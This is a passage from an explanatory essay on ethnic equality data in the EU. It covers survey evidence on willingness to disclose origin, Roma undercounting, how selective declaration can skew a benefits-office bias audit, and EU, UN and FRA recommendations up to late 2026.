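Surveys suggest that most people would disclose their ethnic origin, at least in principle. In a Eurobarometer poll published in 2007, 75% of people in the EU said they would give it anonymously in a census if it helped to combat discrimination. Ethnic minorities, whom the data are meant to help, were somewhat less willing, at 65% in the FRA's first large survey of minorities, carried out in 2008. That survey is probably the source of the "over 65%" support among minorities that ENAR cites. In 2006 the French demographic institute INED tested different questions on about 1,300 employees and students. Most were comfortable giving their family's geographic origin, but ethnic and racial categories caused more unease, particularly among people of North African descent.

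These surveys are old, and the question in the first two was worded favourably, with assurances of anonymity and a good cause. This differs from a request by an employer or benefits office that will link the answer to a score. Behaviour in real censuses is somewhat better evidence. In 2021, 94% of people in England and Wales answered the voluntary question on religion. But the census there had included similar questions for years, without obvious harm to those who answered.

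Roma have much less reason for confidence. In Slovakia's 2021 census, about 156,000 people gave Roma as their first or second nationality (meaning ethnic affiliation). An earlier national survey of Roma communities, which relied on local informants to say who was Roma, estimated the number at more than 400,000. The two figures measure different things, and some people counted in the survey may not regard themselves as Roma, but fear and stigma surely account for part of the difference.

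What this does to an audit depends on who declares. Suppose that only 800 of the 2,000 minority claimants in the benefits example say that they belong to the minority, and the office counts everyone else as "other":

| Who declares their origin | Flag rate, declared minority | Flag rate, everyone else | Measured gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| A random 800 | 18% | 9.3% | 8.7 points |
| 800 people whom the system flags more often | 30% | 8.3% | 21.7 points |

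In the first case the error is small, because the 1,200 minority claimants who do not declare their origin are counted in a much larger group. In the second case, those who declare it live mainly in the listed districts, where everybody already knows their origin and they have little to lose by stating it. Only 10% of the other 1,200 are flagged, so the audit reports more than twice the true gap of ten points. In the earlier example, selective refusal reduced the reported gap to two points. A low response rate can therefore make the reported gap too large or too small, and the office cannot tell which from the answers alone.

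People may also claim an identity they do not have if it brings a benefit. Hungary lets recognised minorities elect their own local councils, and in 2002 anyone could vote or stand in these elections. In the village of Jászladány, the mayor was in a dispute with local Roma over a school, and his wife won a seat on the Roma council. Hungary later restricted the elections to people who register as members of the minority. People have much less reason to claim a false identity in an audit, provided that no answer can affect the person who gives it. This is another reason to use separate forms to collect data for positive action and for bias testing.

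### When data become a reason to wait

The last objection is that governments ask for more data when they already know enough. Roma education is the clearest example, because everyone in the dispute already has evidence that Roma children are taught apart from others. The figures in *D.H.* described Ostrava's schools in the late 1990s. In the FRA's 2024 survey, which the European Commission's *Union of Equality* (2026) cites, 46% of Roma and Traveller children attended a school where all or most pupils were Roma or Travellers. The Commission took Slovakia to the Court of Justice over the segregation of Roma pupils in December 2023 and was still waiting for a judgment in July 2026.

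The figures did make the case against Slovakia possible, and without them the government could have denied the problem. But that does not justify delaying a remedy until the next survey. If a school sends Roma children to a separate building, or a letting agent answers only people with German names, a court can act on that. The objection is much weaker for systems like the one in the benefits office, where statistics are most needed because no individual decision looks wrong and only the pattern reveals a disadvantage.

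Much of the remaining disagreement is over who controls the data, as it is among minority organisations in Germany. ENAR wants minorities to take part at every stage, from writing the questions to analysing the answers, and wants the data used for their benefit. It is unclear who would speak for people who belong to no organisation, or what would happen if a community group vetoed an audit that some of its own members wanted. Still, a benefits office would probably get more replies if it let minority representatives see its questions and deletion rules, and it would risk little by doing so.

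### What the institutions recommend

The UN Committee on the Elimination of Racial Discrimination, which monitors the UN's anti-racism convention, has asked for ethnic data for decades. In 1990 it advised that group membership should normally be based on how people identify themselves. It has repeatedly urged France and Germany to produce better figures on ethnic groups, and in 2020 it called on states to collect data on police practices such as identity checks. Its recommendations are not binding, and neither country has adopted official ethnic categories in response.

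The FRA does much of the collecting itself. It asks minorities in many member states the same survey questions, so it can show, for instance, that 45% of people of African descent felt they had suffered discrimination in the previous five years, a figure de Groot reports. The surveys are slow, and in November 2026 the agency was still publishing findings from 2022. ENAR instead wants comparable data from all member states. It claimed before Brexit that Britain was the only EU country with comprehensive equality data, which understates how much Ireland does. The Irish census has asked about ethnic or cultural background since 2006.

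The EU's most specific advice is a non-binding guidance note from 2021 on equality data based on racial or ethnic origin. Experts from the member states wrote it in a working group that the FRA supports. It recommends self-identification, voluntary answers and consultation with the communities concerned, and treats citizenship and birthplace as incomplete substitutes for ethnic origin.

The Anti-Racism Strategy 2026–2030, which the European Commission published on 20 January 2026, refers to this note and promises further steps. The FRA will run a fourth survey of immigrants and their descendants and another survey of Roma. A group at Eurostat, the EU's statistics office, is writing guidelines to make national figures more comparable, and a new Eurobarometer on discrimination will follow in 2027. The strategy also cites an estimate by the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries,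 that racial and ethnic discrimination costs the EU up to €12.7 billion a year in lost output. Such figures are rough, and an earlier estimate for the European Parliament ranged from €2.4 billion to €10.7 billion.

The main promise is a recommendation on collecting, analysing and using equality data broken down by group. The strategy said the European Commission would "prepare" it, taking account of any extra administrative burden. In its July review, the Commission said only that it "will work on" one. By early November it had held a high-level event on equality data. Inclusion Europe, a group representing people with intellectual disabilities, reports in *Equality data must include everyone* (2026) that it spoke there. The recommendation had apparently not appeared by early December 2026.

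Both documents add that the recommendation will be "in line with national legal frameworks". A Commission recommendation could not override the French constitution in any case, so the phrase mostly signals that the Commission will not challenge France's constitutional limits. The Commission could still usefully ask every statistics office to offer the kind of record linking that showed how large the disparity in DUO's checks was, using whatever categories its national law allows. Those would be birthplace and parents' birthplace in France, and could be ethnic group in Ireland.
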